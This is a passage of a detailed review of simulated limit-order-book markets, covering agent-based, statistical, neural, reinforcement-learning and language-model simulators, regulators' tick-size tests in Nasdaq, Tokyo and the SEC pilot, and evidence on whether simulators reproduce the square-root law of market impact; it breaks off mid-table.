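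In a queue-reactive model, the rates at which orders arrive depend on how many shares are waiting in the book. Our order has emptied three price levels, so new orders arrive at the rates recorded in the real market when those queues were short. If sellers usually filled such gaps quickly in the recorded data, they also do so in the simulation. But the rates don't depend on how the queues became short. A large purchase and a wave of cancellations produce the same response if they leave the same book, although real traders might interpret them very differently.

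These models are easy to fit and quick to run. A researcher can estimate many of the rates by counting events and dividing by time, without the trial and error that ABIDES requires. Nigmatulin and colleagues fitted each model to one month of messages for one share. The queue-reactive model has 90 parameters, the Hawkes model about 400 and the zero-intelligence model about 1,500. All of them generate 40,000 messages in about four seconds on an ordinary processor. In the tests on AMD shares, though, neither the zero-intelligence nor the Hawkes model produced an impact large enough to identify.

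A simulator can also mix approaches. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) combines a neural model of order arrivals with the trend-following and value traders from ABIDES.

### Predicting the next message

A generative order-flow model works much like a language model, but it predicts exchange messages instead of text. Each message gives the type of event, the side, the price, the size and the time. During training, the network learns to predict the next message from the recorded messages before it. To simulate a market, the researcher gives the network a sequence of real messages, and it generates the next one. The matching engine processes that message, the program adds it to the network's input, and the cycle repeats.

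When the tested agent buys 700 shares, the matching engine fills the order. The purchase then enters the network's input like any other message and changes its next predictions. If new sell orders or further purchases tended to follow large purchases in the training data, they will tend to follow this one. The reaction comes entirely from patterns in that data, without a hand-written rule.

Part of the simulated price move is still mechanical. Nigmatulin and colleagues separated this part from the network's reaction by running each simulation twice. In the normal run, the network received the injected orders. In the blind run, the matching engine filled the same orders, but the program hid them from the network. Across five networks and five shares, the peak impact was at least three times as large in the normal run as in the blind run, so most of the impact came from the networks' reactions.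 This comparison doesn't show whether the networks react by the right amount.

There is reason to doubt the networks' reactions even before measuring them. The networks learn what usually follows a purchase, which is not the same as what the purchase causes, as with Farmer and Zamani's informational component. A network may therefore react to a test order as if there had been news, even if the tested agent bought for no reason. More training data of the same kind won't fix this.

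Keeping track of earlier orders is also a problem for the networks. To make the injected orders 10% of all market orders, the researchers needed nine other market orders between each child order and the next. Only 2.3% of AMD's messages are market orders, so the network had to generate about 400 messages between child orders, and about 40,000 for a metaorder of 100. Three of the networks had trained on windows of 500 messages, which would contain at most two child orders. The networks carry an internal state from one message to the next, so older orders can still affect later messages, but training on such short windows does little to train them to track a purchase that lasts for hours.

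The prices also drift when nobody intervenes, by 251 ticks (the smallest possible price steps) in one AMD simulation. The researchers therefore ran every test with purchases and with sales, and took half the difference between the resulting price moves, which cancels any drift common to both.

The five networks have between 55 million and 120 million parameters and were trained on four years of messages for eight shares. Producing 40,000 messages takes 39 to 54 seconds on a powerful graphics processor (GPU), or about 12 minutes for the two versions with a longer window of 4,000 messages. Because the model contains no traders, a researcher can't increase the number of momentum traders. This makes it hard to test how the same order would fare in a market with, say, half as many market makers.

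### Trained traders, and the recorded orders around them

Hand-written background agents follow invented, fixed rules, while real traders change their strategies when they lose money. An obvious improvement is to let the background agents learn too.

Mohl, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *JaxMARL-HFT*, built a fast simulator and used it to train a market maker and an execution agent at the same time in the same order book. The execution agent has to buy or sell a set number of shares. Each agent has its own neural network and learns about the other only by observing the market.

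The market also includes recorded messages from a year of trading in Amazon shares. At each step, the simulator turns the agents' decisions into orders, shuffles them, and then adds the next batch of these messages, 100 in the main experiment. The recorded messages are the same whatever the agents do.

After our 700-share purchase, the trained market maker can observe the emptier book and change its quotes at the next step, but the recorded traders can't react. A seller who posted an order at $585.95 on the original day posts it at $585.95 again, far below the new best ask of $586.89. A few such orders bring the price back towards its recorded path, as in any other replay. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, a thesis that uses the same simulator, acknowledges that the recorded participants don't reprice or withdraw, which amounts to assuming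 that price impact is negligible. The trained market maker's reactions only partly make up for this.

The learning agents may not react much either. The trained market maker in JaxMARL-HFT chose not to trade between 61% and 98% of the time, depending on the training run, according to Lejmi. The execution agent had only 600 shares to trade per episode, in orders of at most 50. The market maker therefore never trained against a learning opponent that bought 700 shares at once, and its response to one would have little basis in its training.

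The execution agent paid more when it faced the trained market maker than when it faced a standard formula for setting quotes, which is some sign of a real interaction. But Mohl and colleagues leave measuring market impact to future work, along with replacing the recorded messages with a generative model. That replacement would matter more for impact than adding another learning agent.

minABIDES, which Byrd (2025), in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, introduced, has a similar limitation. It feeds in a complete recorded stream of Nasdaq orders and lets the user add hand-written momentum, value, noise, market-making and order-imbalance traders. In the published experiments, only the agent under test learns. The added traders do respond to a large purchase, but they are the least capable participants. They lost money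 on average against the recorded orders, which, as Byrd notes, came partly from sophisticated banks and hedge funds. So the weak traders can react and the strong ones can't.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) notes that ABIDES can also replay recorded order books, so the simulator's name alone doesn't show whether other orders could respond to the agent's. Readers of any study that trained a trading agent "in simulation" should check whether they could.

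A simple fix is to keep the recording and use a formula to add the impact of the agent's orders. One of the replay models that Nigmatulin and colleagues used for comparison shifts all later recorded messages whenever a purchase uses up the best price level. Another adds a price jump that gradually fades to two-thirds of its original size. This can be a sensible way to train an agent if the formula is right, but the simulation can't provide evidence about impact because the researcher chose the formula that determines it.

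Some researchers use no recorded orders. Mohl and colleagues describe a project by Yao and colleagues in which learning agents supply all the orders. The project reproduced several stylised facts from one day of data. Van Oort and colleagues also placed learning agents in their simulated American market, and found that combining adaptive agents with detailed trading rules made the data more realistic. The agents' reaction to our purchase depends on what they were rewarded for in training. A market maker that kept losing money to persistent buyers during training should learn to raise its price after a large purchase. This is closer to how real market makers developed their behaviour, but the reactions are realistic only if the rewards and the other agents were realistic.

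Mohl and colleagues argue that learning reduces the number of free parameters, since nobody has to specify each strategy by hand. This is only partly true of their own experiment, because they still had to choose rewards, penalties, order sizes and menus of allowed actions. They also admit that training is still hard to stabilise without strongly simplified choices.

JaxMARL-HFT's main advantage is speed. With one agent of each type acting at random, it processed about 2.2 million recorded messages a second on a single GPU by running 4,000 markets in parallel. In the same comparison, ABIDES-Gym processed about 73,000 orders a second on 64 processor cores. At that rate per core, a single core would need roughly 35 seconds to process 40,000 orders. minABIDES processes about 5,000 messages a second.

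### Language-model investors

None of the traders described so far can read the news. Language models can, but they are far too slow to place orders every few microseconds. *MarketSim* (Piao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each investment firm into two parts. A language model acts as the fund manager. It reads news, policy documents, company reports and market data, then estimates the right price and sets weights on different trading strategies. Fast, rule-based traders pick strategies according to those weights and send the orders. Including retail investors and market makers, the market has more than 15,000 participants.

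The immediate reaction to our 700-share purchase is much like that in ABIDES. Market makers adjust their quotes to the higher volume and volatility, momentum traders may buy, and value traders sell if the price is above their firm's estimate. The reaction starts to differ when the fund managers next review the market. They receive data on prices and the order book, and a manager may conclude that a trader has private information and raise its estimate from $585.65 to $586.20. Its value traders then start buying at $586.11, because the price is below the new estimate. The retail value investors follow, because they trade on the average of the managers' estimates.

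A purchase in MarketSim can change what other investors believe a share is worth, which is impossible with a fixed fundamental value. This is the approach's most attractive feature for studying impact, but the size of the effect depends on how a language model interprets a price rise, and nobody has fitted this interpretation to data on real fund managers. The investor profiles and the news come from the real world, but the designer chooses the prompts, the model and the timing of the reviews.

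*MarketSim* reproduces five stylised facts and follows real prices with an average error of 3.48%. That is good for a simulation driven by news, but the error would be about $20 on our share, whereas the purchase raised the price by 47.5 cents. Comparing paired runs with and without the order would remove some of this error. But language models' answers vary, so two runs may diverge for reasons unrelated to the order, and a researcher might need a great many pairs to find the effect. The test events include famous ones, such as the market's response to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and a language model trained after those events may reproduce price movements from its training data.

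Other projects let language models trade directly, usually on a much smaller scale. StockAgent, as *Shachi* (2025) describes it, has 50 language-model traders that take turns over ten simulated days. Taking turns removes the race to react first, which is a large part of what happens after a big order on a real exchange. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) tests four scenarios, including the impact of a large trader, and concludes that its agents mirror human behaviour better than traditional economic models do.

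The evidence is mixed on whether agents that give humanlike reasons for their trades also help to produce a humanlike market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put language models into a classic laboratory experiment in which buyers and sellers make each other offers. Groups of people usually settle near the price at which supply equals demand, but the language models did so less reliably.

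### The five approaches compared

Running costs are for about 40,000 messages where a figure is available.

| Source of orders | What reacts to a large purchase | What researchers fit to data | Free parameters | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written agents (ABIDES) | Fixed rules applied to the new price | Numbers of agents, arrival rates, order sizes, fundamental value | Up to 15 in one calibration, plus the choice of rules | Roughly 35 seconds on one processor core |
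| Arrival rates (zero-intelligence, Hawkes, queue-reactive) | Rates that depend on the price, recent orders or the queues | The rates, from a month of messages | About 90 to 1,500 | About 4 seconds on a processor |
| Generative order-flow models | Predictions based on an input that now includes the purchase | The whole network, from four years of messages | 55 to 120 million | 39 seconds to 12 minutes on a GPU |
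| Trained agents (JaxMARL-HFT) | The learned policies, but not the recorded orders | Little, since the policies come from rewards and the other orders from a recording | Network weights, rewards and allowed actions | Well under a second on a GPU running 4,000 markets at once, plus training |
| Language-model investors (MarketSim) | Rule-based traders at once, and price estimates later | Little, though news and investor profiles are real | No clear count: prompts, model, timing of reviews | Repeated language-model calls for every fund manager |

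## How have regulators and exchanges used simulated markets to test rules, and were the forecasts right?

Exchanges tested trading rules in simulated markets long before anyone used such markets to test AI agents. The method is to simulate the market under the old rule and then under the new one, with the same kinds of traders, and compare the results. Where researchers could later check the forecasts against a real market, most were right about the direction of the change. They were much weaker on its size, and several gave no size at all.

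The easiest forecasts to check are about the tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can change. With a tick of five cents, a trader can bid $10.00 or $10.05 but nothing in between. A smaller tick lets buyers and sellers quote closer prices, which makes trading cheaper. But it also costs less to jump ahead of someone else's order, which may discourage people from posting large orders. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

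### Nasdaq before the switch to pennies

In the late 1990s, American shares traded in sixteenths of a dollar but were due to switch to pennies. Nasdaq commissioned the company BiosGroup to simulate the effects of the switch. Outkin, who helped build the model, describes it in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (2012).

The simulated market had one stock, traded by investors and market makers. The investors received noisy readings of the stock's fundamental value, much as in ABIDES, and the market makers inferred what they could from the investors' orders. Some traders followed fixed strategies, while others learned theirs by reinforcement learning. When a trader went bankrupt, an evolutionary procedure chose its replacement's strategy. The team also had Nasdaq's audit trail, which researchers rarely get. It identified the market maker behind each trade, so the team could partly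 reconstruct the strategies of real firms.

Before the switch, the team made six main forecasts:

- prices would become worse at reflecting information;
- trading volume would rise, by anything from 15% to 600%;
- investors as a group would not clearly gain or lose;
- market makers would shift abruptly to different strategies;
- spreads (the gap between the best bid and the best ask) would cluster more often at particular values;
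- "parasitic" strategies, which exploit other traders' orders, would work better.

Some arithmetic helps explain the last forecast. Suppose an investor is bidding $20 a share for 1,000 shares. To get ahead of that bid, another trader has to bid at least one tick more, which costs an extra $62.50 if the tick is a sixteenth of a dollar and $10 if it is one cent.

Nasdaq began pricing stocks in pennies over six weeks from 12 March 2001. Outkin compared the forecasts with a study by Nasdaq's own economists and found that the data strongly supported most of them. As forecast, quotes clustered, market makers changed their strategies, and stepping ahead of customers' orders became more common. High-frequency trading, which Outkin associates with predatory strategies, later became very popular, partly because of the smaller tick.

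This is a decent record, but less impressive than it sounds. The team had already seen market makers change strategies in data from 1997, when the tick fell from an eighth to a sixteenth. A forecast that investors won't clearly gain or lose is hard to get wrong. Outkin called the evidence on how well prices reflect information "indirect". The only numerical forecast was for volume, and it ranged from a barely noticeable rise to a sevenfold one. Outkin's summary of the results doesn't include the outcome, although the *Validation* chapter of Darley and Outkin's (2007) book on the model has a section on volume. The modellers also assessed their own forecasts. Every Nasdaq stock switched within weeks, while technology shares were collapsing, so there was no group of unaffected stocks for comparison.

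The forecast about parasitic strategies holds up best. It was specific and could have been wrong, and it described a problem that regulators argued about for much of the next decade.

### Tokyo and its rivals

Smaller trading venues were competing with the Tokyo Stock Exchange by offering finer ticks, and the exchange wanted to know how much business it would lose with a coarse tick. Mizuta and colleagues simulated this competition in a 2013 working paper for the Japan Exchange Group (JPX), the exchange's parent company. *An agent-based model for designing a financial market that works well* (Mizuta, 2019) also describes the study.

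The model has 1,000 traders who take turns to place an order for one share. Each trader forecasts the share's return as a weighted average:

expected return = (w₁ × log(F/P) + w₂ × past return + w₃ × noise) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Here P is the current price and F is the fundamental value, which never changes. The first term makes a trader expect a rise when the share is cheap, and the second makes the trader follow trends. The weights differ from trader to trader. If F is 10,000, P is 9,900, the recent return is −0.5%, the noise is zero and the weights are equal, the trader expects a rise of about 0.17%.

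The traders can use either of two markets, which differ only in their ticks and their initial shares of trading. An order that can trade immediately goes to whichever market has the better price. All other orders are split at random in proportion to each market's recent volume. The main market starts with 90% of the trading. Some of the results after 500 simulated days were:

| Main market's tick (% of price) | Rival's tick (% of price) | Main market's share of trading |
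|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.05% | 0.01% | 6% |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 70% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 77% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 90% |

In the first and fourth rows, the rival's tick is ten times finer than the main market's. The main market loses all its trading in one case and 13 percentage points of market share in the other. Mizuta explains this by comparing the tick with the share's short-term volatility, about 0.05% in the model. If the tick is larger than the price's usual small movements, a lot of trading takes place at prices between the main market's steps, which only the rival offers. If the tick is already smaller than those movements, an even finer one adds little. Mizuta concludes that a market with a tick below this threshold will rarely lose business. This is slightly overstated, since a main market with a tick of 0.02% still lost a fifth or more of its trading when the rival's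 tick was finer.

Mizuta and colleagues then looked at 439 Japanese stocks in 2012 and again found that the alternative venues had larger market shares in stocks with coarser ticks. This supports the explanation, but it compares different stocks, so it doesn't show what happens when an exchange changes the tick.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange's tick cuts in 2014 provided that test. In January the exchange cut the tick for shares priced above ¥3,000 in the TOPIX 100, an index of large companies, and in July it cut the tick for those below ¥5,000. Global Trading's *Changing Tick Sizes In Japan* (2014) reports that an index of how widely trading was spread across venues fell by about 0.15 for the 30 stocks affected in January, and stayed lower. Trading was moving back to the main exchange, as the simulation implied. Nagahori (2014), in *TSE Tick Sizes*, adds that investors became more interested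 in trading mid-sized companies on alternative venues. This also fits the simulation, because the exchange had not cut the tick for those stocks. However, Nagahori was an executive at one of the alternative venues, Chi-X Japan, and had a reason to stress its growth.

The model correctly predicted which way trading would move but greatly overestimated how much. In the simulation, a main market with a coarse tick eventually lost all of its trading. In reality, Nagahori presented it as progress that the share of trading done elsewhere had passed 10% in several well-known mid-sized stocks. The simulated traders sent orders wherever volume was growing, so a small lead kept widening. Real investors have brokers, habits and contracts that slow this shift.

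It is unclear whether the simulation influenced Tokyo's decision. Saito, then chief executive of JPX, cited only evidence from the real market when he explained the programme in a letter to the SEC. The spread that investors actually paid on TOPIX 100 shares had fallen by 3.8 bp, saving them ¥99.2 billion a year, though fewer shares were waiting at the best prices. For shares between ¥3,000 and ¥5,000, the exchange planned to raise the tick from ¥0.5 back to ¥1 because few of them had spreads below ¥1. Mizuta's threshold gives a similar reason for not making ticks too fine, but the exchange learned this by trying the smaller tick in the real market.

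A much simpler method did forecast sizes in Tokyo. Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum (2015), in *How to predict the consequences of a tick value change*, used a formula and no simulated traders. They start with a number, η, which is half the ratio of price moves that continue in the same direction to moves that reverse. When the tick is too coarse, the price bounces back and forth between two steps, so η is low. For a share whose spread is normally one tick, a market order costs on average (0.5 − η) × tick. After a change of tick, the formula predicts:

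new η = (old η + 0.1) × √(old tick / new tick) − 0.1

Canon had an η of 0.06 when its tick was ¥5, so a market order cost about ¥2.20 per share. For a tick of ¥1, the formula predicted an η of 0.26 and a cost of ¥0.24. The actual figures were 0.23 and ¥0.27. The average error in η was below 18% across 12 stocks in the first phase and below 17% across 48 stocks in the second. Huang and colleagues published this after the event, but each prediction used only data from before the change. The formula has one narrow use and stops giving usable numbers once a share's spread exceeds one tick. Within those limits, Huang and colleagues predicted the size of the effect for each stock and compared it with the result, which neither the Nasdaq nor the Tokyo simulation did.

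### Crashes and bond funds

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes in what is now called the Flash Crash. A joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, described how a fund had begun selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's algorithm executed this metaorder at a fixed participation rate, aiming for 9% of the market's recent volume regardless of price, so it sold faster when frantic trading pushed up the volume. Prices began to recover after the exchange's systems halted E-mini trading for five seconds.

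Paddrik and colleagues built an agent-based model of the E-mini market to study the crash. The crash had already happened, so the model didn't forecast it, but researchers can use the model to study what would have given a warning. In their review *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, central bank researchers Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025) describe later results in which the best early warnings came from measures that use detailed order-book data. Usually only exchanges and regulators have this data.

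Other models of this kind have tested circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. According to the review, Bank of England researchers found in 2018 that faster high-frequency traders caused more flash crashes in their model, while circuit breakers made the crashes rarer and smaller. A pause may help by giving slower buyers time to arrive. According to *Market Liquidity and Heterogeneity in Investor Decision Cycle* (Bookstaber, Foley and Tivnan, 2015), traders who must sell to repay loans typically have to do so within a day, but the investors who might buy from them have no such deadline and may even slow down when prices are volatile.

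The five-second halt in 2010 fits this explanation, but it is one event, and nobody can rerun that afternoon without the halt. The models' results agree on the direction of the effect, which is some evidence for it, but the models could share a mistake because their designers all had the same crash in mind.

Braun-Munzinger, Liu and Turrell modelled the corporate bond market in a 2016 Bank of England working paper. When investors withdraw money from a bond fund, the fund may have to sell bonds, which pushes prices down and yields up. They studied how this changes as more money moves into passive funds, which follow an index and don't look for bargains. Borsos and colleagues report that, in the model, a larger share of passive funds raised the risk of extreme jumps in yields. They also report that spreading withdrawals over a longer period softened the effect of a shock when unusually many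 investors wanted to leave.

Both results seem plausible, but neither has had a test like Tokyo's. Passive investing has grown gradually, alongside many other changes, so there is no single date to compare markets before and after. If yields jump in the next panic, it will be hard to tell how much of the jump is due to passive funds. This may not matter much to the Bank, which can use the model to decide which risks to watch without knowing how many basis points yields would move.

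### The American test on real stocks

The SEC instead tested a rule on real companies in its Tick Size Pilot. Some in Congress believed that penny ticks had made small companies' stocks unprofitable for market makers and so discouraged firms from going public. For two years from October 2016, the pilot widened the tick to five cents for some smaller stocks.

Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) describes the pilot's design. The exchanges and FINRA picked 2,399 stocks worth at most $3 billion each and sorted them by company value, share price and trading volume. From these categories they randomly drew three test groups of 400 stocks each and left the rest as a control group. Traders had to quote Group 1 stocks in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between. In Group 2, most trades also had to be in five-cent steps. Group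 3 added a "trade-at" rule, which mostly stopped off-exchange venues from matching the best public price unless they were displaying it.

The changes from before the pilot to the period under the new rules were:

| | Control | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (bp) | +1% | +14% | +14% | +24% |
| Shares waiting at the best prices | +25% | +335% | +369% | +471% |
| Daily volume | +20% | −3% | +8% | +18% |
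| Market makers' profit per share | +9% | +45% | +17% | +38% |
| Off-exchange share of trading (percentage points) | +1.8 | +7.5 | +6.6 | −4.9 |

These figures are useful because they include a control group, which Nasdaq did not have in 2001. Volume rose by 8% in Group 2 but by 20% in the control group, where nothing had changed, so the 8% rise is not evidence of success. Rosenblatt Securities suggests that the stock market rally after the November 2016 election may explain the general rise.

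The averages also combine opposite effects. In Group 1, the quoted spread of the stocks with the tightest spreads rose from 26 to 74 bp. For the stocks with the widest spreads, it fell from 162 to 135 bp, while similar control stocks barely changed. The huge increase in shares at the best prices came largely from orders that had been scattered over five one-cent steps and were now gathered at a single price. Within five or ten cents of the best price, Groups 1 and 2 had about as many orders as the control group.

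A simulation could have shown the SEC some of this in an afternoon. When the minimum tick is five cents, a stock can't keep a two-cent spread, and orders bunch together because there are fewer prices to choose from. Any simulator with a proper order book will show both effects. The SEC could also have simulated ticks of two, three or ten cents, which the pilot did not test, without making real investors pay wider spreads for two years.

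The movement between venues would have been harder to predict. Trading in Groups 1 and 2 shifted off the exchanges, probably because traders could deal inside the five-cent spread or avoid the longer queues by trading off-exchange. A simulation would show this only if its designers had included off-exchange venues and traders who switch to them. One firm also earned 62% of all market makers' profits. A simulation with similar market makers would miss this concentration, and the results might depend heavily on how that one firm reacted. No order-book model could have predicted whether more companies would go public.

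For some rules, regulators need to know the size of an effect as well as its direction. It was fairly obvious that a wider tick would raise market makers' profits, but the policy was based on the idea that investors' extra costs would go to market makers, who would use the money to support small companies. *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks* cites a rise of about 40% in market makers' daily profits from a tick five times as large, and argues that the policy is inefficient if they receive only a fraction of what investors lose. A simulation that correctly predicted only that profits would rise would not have shown whether the policy was efficient.

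*Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality* (2023) trained learning agents in a simulated market and found that smaller ticks made prices less stable. It presented this result as agreeing with the SEC's tick-size pilot, but the pilot made ticks larger. Spreads widened under the larger tick, so the pilot doesn't support the paper's conclusion and, for stocks with tight spreads, suggests the opposite.

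### How much these models influence decisions

Borsos and colleagues cite agent-based work from 24 central banks and seven other public institutions. Research on payment systems came early, and models of financial stability have dominated since the crisis of 2007–09. They conclude that agent-based models have become effective complementary tools for central banks.

The breadth of this work is weaker evidence that the models influenced decisions than it might seem. The review counts a paper as a central bank's if at least one author worked there, with the caveat that such research doesn't necessarily represent the bank's views. It also defines agent-based models broadly enough to include network models of bank failures and system-wide stress tests, most of which contain no order book. Central bank staff wrote the review and want to see the method used more, but they describe only a few examples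 of models used in policy work, compared with a long list of research papers.

Van Oort and colleagues, who build market simulators themselves, write that models of trading in particular "have largely remained an academic novelty". They suggest this is because many models leave out important details of how trading works, and because their simple traders behave in far fewer ways than real ones. They argue that to be useful to policymakers, a model has to match the market in question, offer insight into it and earn some trust.

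Mizuta replies that a model for designing markets should aim to show how a rule affects prices, not to be realistic, because every extra detail makes the cause harder to find and gives the researcher another parameter to adjust until the output looks right. Mizuta says the Nasdaq model had "too many parameters". The Tokyo model was simple enough for others to examine, and a separate mathematical model later produced the same result about ticks. As of April 2019, 9 of JPX's 30 working papers used simulated markets. But even Mizuta says that the contribution of such simulations to real rules "has not been great yet".

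Both sides have a point because they use models for different purposes. A simple model can be enough to discover that ticks below a certain size stop mattering, but it can't predict what a particular firm's next order will cost.

### Why a correct direction says little about impact

To test a rule, regulators and exchanges usually need to know only whether a measure such as the spread is higher or lower in a simulated market with the rule than in one without it. Suppose the real spread is 6 bp under the old rule and would be 4 bp under the new one, and a crude simulator gives 18 bp and 12 bp. The simulation still correctly shows that the new rule would narrow the spread, because both of its figures are too large by the same factor of three.

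A test of one agent's market impact also compares two runs, one with the agent and one without. But if the other simulated traders react too strongly or too weakly, the comparison doesn't cancel that error, because their reaction is what the test measures.

In the earlier example, an order for 1% of a share's daily volume costs about 6.7 bp in impact on average. If the agent expects to gain 12 bp before this cost, it should make 5.3 bp in the real market. In a simulator whose traders react half as strongly as real ones, it appears to make 8.7 bp. In one whose traders react twice as strongly, it appears to lose 1.3 bp. Buying pushes the price up in all three markets, and larger orders push it up further. Both simulators would therefore pass a check on direction, but the first would encourage the firm to trade too much and the second would lead it to reject a profitable agent.

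An experiment by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, gives an idea of how large such errors can be. MITRE (2023) described it in a letter urging the SEC to use simulations alongside or instead of pilots, which the industry had resisted. MITRE simulated trading in two invented stocks priced at around $100, using four tick sizes from 0.1 cents to 5 cents and two mixes of traders. The average spread was about $1.14 when most were zero-intelligence traders and about $0.35 when most adjusted their prices to what they observed in the market.

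Changing the tick made far less difference. Four ticks allow six comparisons for each population, and only one in each was statistically significant, with gaps of two to three cents. MITRE concluded that traders' behaviour mattered more than the tick for stocks like these. It acknowledged that the trial included no traders who changed strategy in response to the tick and no stocks whose spreads the tick held wide. Those stocks changed most in the SEC's pilot.

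So the designer's choice of background traders changed the spread by a factor of three. Someone comparing two tick sizes can use the same traders for both and hope that the choice affects both results equally. That doesn't work for measuring an agent's impact, which may be very different with different traders. The successes in New York and Tokyo are therefore weak evidence that a simulator can measure that impact accurately. Testing this requires comparing the simulated impact with the measured impact of real trades.

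## Do simulated markets reproduce the impact of real trades?

Judging by the tests so far, simulated markets mostly don't reproduce the impact of real trades. In the most thorough test, Nigmatulin and colleagues sent a large order into five neural networks that generate exchange messages, and all five reacted far too strongly. On AMD shares, the simulated price moved roughly four to seventeen times as far as it should have and showed no credible sign of coming back afterwards. Simpler simulators tend to react too weakly or not at all. A few produce a realistic impact curve, but usually because their designers built it in.

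### What a simulator has to match

A simulator should match two numbers in the square-root law. The exponent is 0.5, because impact grows with the square root of the order's size. The amplitude, the constant Y, sets how many basis points an order of a given size costs. A simulator should also reproduce relaxation, the partial return of the price after the order ends.

The exponent is well established for shares. Earlier studies, such as *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* by Almgren, Thum, Hauptmann and Li (2005), mostly relied on the records of a single broker or fund, whose orders may not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used the records of every account that traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They counted a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction as one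 metaorder, and kept only stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders. The exchange reassigned its account codes in 2015, so they treated each stock before and after the change as separate cases, giving 2,299 in total.

The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across cases. To find out how much of that variation was real, Sato and Kanazawa generated artificial prices that followed the square-root law exactly and measured them in the same way. They again got 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. So the measurement accounts for the small shortfall from 0.5 and nearly all the variation between stocks. Across 1,293 individual traders, the exponent averaged 0.493, with much more scatter.

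The amplitude, Y, is less settled. In the Tokyo data it averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders, while many other studies put it near 0.5. Some of the gap may come from how daily volatility is measured, because switching between two common measures changes Y by a factor of about 1.7. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated values between 0.63 and 0.77 for Apple shares, but had to guess which anonymous orders belonged together and fixed the exponent at 0.5 in advance.

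Relaxation is the hardest of the three to measure. In the studies that Nigmatulin and colleagues use as their reference, impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the metaorder's duration, and to about half after ten times its duration. But *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* puts the lasting impact close to zero when the trader had no special information. *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* (Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers disagree. The decay is slow, so the measurement can run into the following days, when ordinary price moves obscure it. Investors also tend to follow one metaorder with another in the same direction, which sustains the impact.

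Crypto markets may not follow the square-root law. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, studied Hyperliquid, a crypto futures exchange whose public records show the account behind every order. Traders there can ask the exchange to split a large order, or metaorder, into regular child orders, which makes the plan visible to everyone. For 465,000 of these visible metaorders, the exponent was 0.30, so an order four times as large had only about 1.5 times the impact. No single exponent fitted the 4.3 million hidden metaorders, because impact barely changed with size among the smallest, rose steeply among mid-sized ones and levelled off among the largest.

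Impact also depended on how the trader executed the order. Across both groups, doubling the participation rate raised impact by about 9%, while trading for twice as long (measured by market volume) raised it by about 24%. Under the square-root law, either change would raise it by 41%. Traders chose whether to announce their orders, so the visible and hidden groups may differ in other ways. Even so, the square-root law's exponent of 0.5 may not be the right target for a simulated crypto market.

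It isn't obvious what the square-root curve measures, even in the Tokyo data. *The "double" square-root law* randomly shuffled the traders' identities, which combined different traders' orders into metaorders that nobody had decided to place. These followed the same curve as real metaorders. The paper concludes that impact comes from the orders themselves, not from any information behind them.

The result also suggests that the curve shows how orders and prices move together, whether or not one trader caused the move. Running a simulation with and without an order measures only the price change that the order caused, which is probably smaller than the curve shows. If so, a simulator whose impact lies above the curve overstates the true impact by more than the gap between them.

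### Why realistic data isn't enough

Researchers have usually judged simulators by how closely their output resembles real data. Wheeler and Varner (2024) showed in *MarketGPT* that their generative order-flow model reproduces several stylised facts. LOB-Bench, a benchmark for generated order-book data, compares that data with real data on the distributions of spreads, volumes, waiting times between messages and the balance of buy and sell orders. It also measures how the price responds to a single event, but not to a metaorder.

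Matching a real market's statistics doesn't show that a simulator reproduces the impact of trades, because a recording of that market would match them too, and a recording can't react to the agent under test. When Nigmatulin and colleagues ran a recording through their own tests, it passed the check on ordinary market behaviour but showed no measurable impact for any of their five stocks.

A neural network that generates more realistic data doesn't reliably reproduce impact better either. On AMD, a network called Mamba3 produced more realistic data than one called S5-120M, according to one LOB-Bench score. Mamba3 scored 0.106 and S5-120M scored 0.142, where zero means that the generated and real distributions are identical. But Mamba3's amplitude was 7.7, more than three times that of S5-120M, and its exponent was further from 0.5.

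Across the benchmark's 13 models, those whose output more closely resembled real market data had more realistic impact exponents for Google's shares (a correlation of 0.54) but less realistic ones for Microsoft's (−0.71). Both correlations are imprecise because the sample is so small. Still, a developer who picks the simulator with the most realistic output has no good reason to expect it to reproduce impact realistically.

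### Sending test orders into neural networks

The benchmark measures impact by adding a metaorder to the simulated market. For each stock, the researchers started a network on a stretch of real messages from January 2026 and then injected 100 market orders of the median size for that stock. They spaced these orders to make up 10% of all market orders. They ran the test 1,024 times with purchases and 1,024 times with sales, spread over 20 trading days.

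If the price rises 30 ticks in the purchase runs and falls 10 in the sale runs, the impact is half the difference between the two changes, or 20 ticks, and the other 10 ticks of the rise are drift.

To measure relaxation, they injected only ten orders, stopped, and let the network run for ten times as long as the orders had taken.

The researchers also checked their method by planting artificial impact with a known exponent in real data. The method's estimates of the exponent were always too low, but by at most 0.11. In 500 trials with no impact planted, the method never detected any.

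The results for the five networks were:

| Stock | Size of the metaorder (shares) | Exponent | Amplitude (Y) | Impact remaining at the end (1 = peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 2,000 | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 | 0.88–1.36 |
| Microsoft | 1,900 | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 | 0.72–1.21 |
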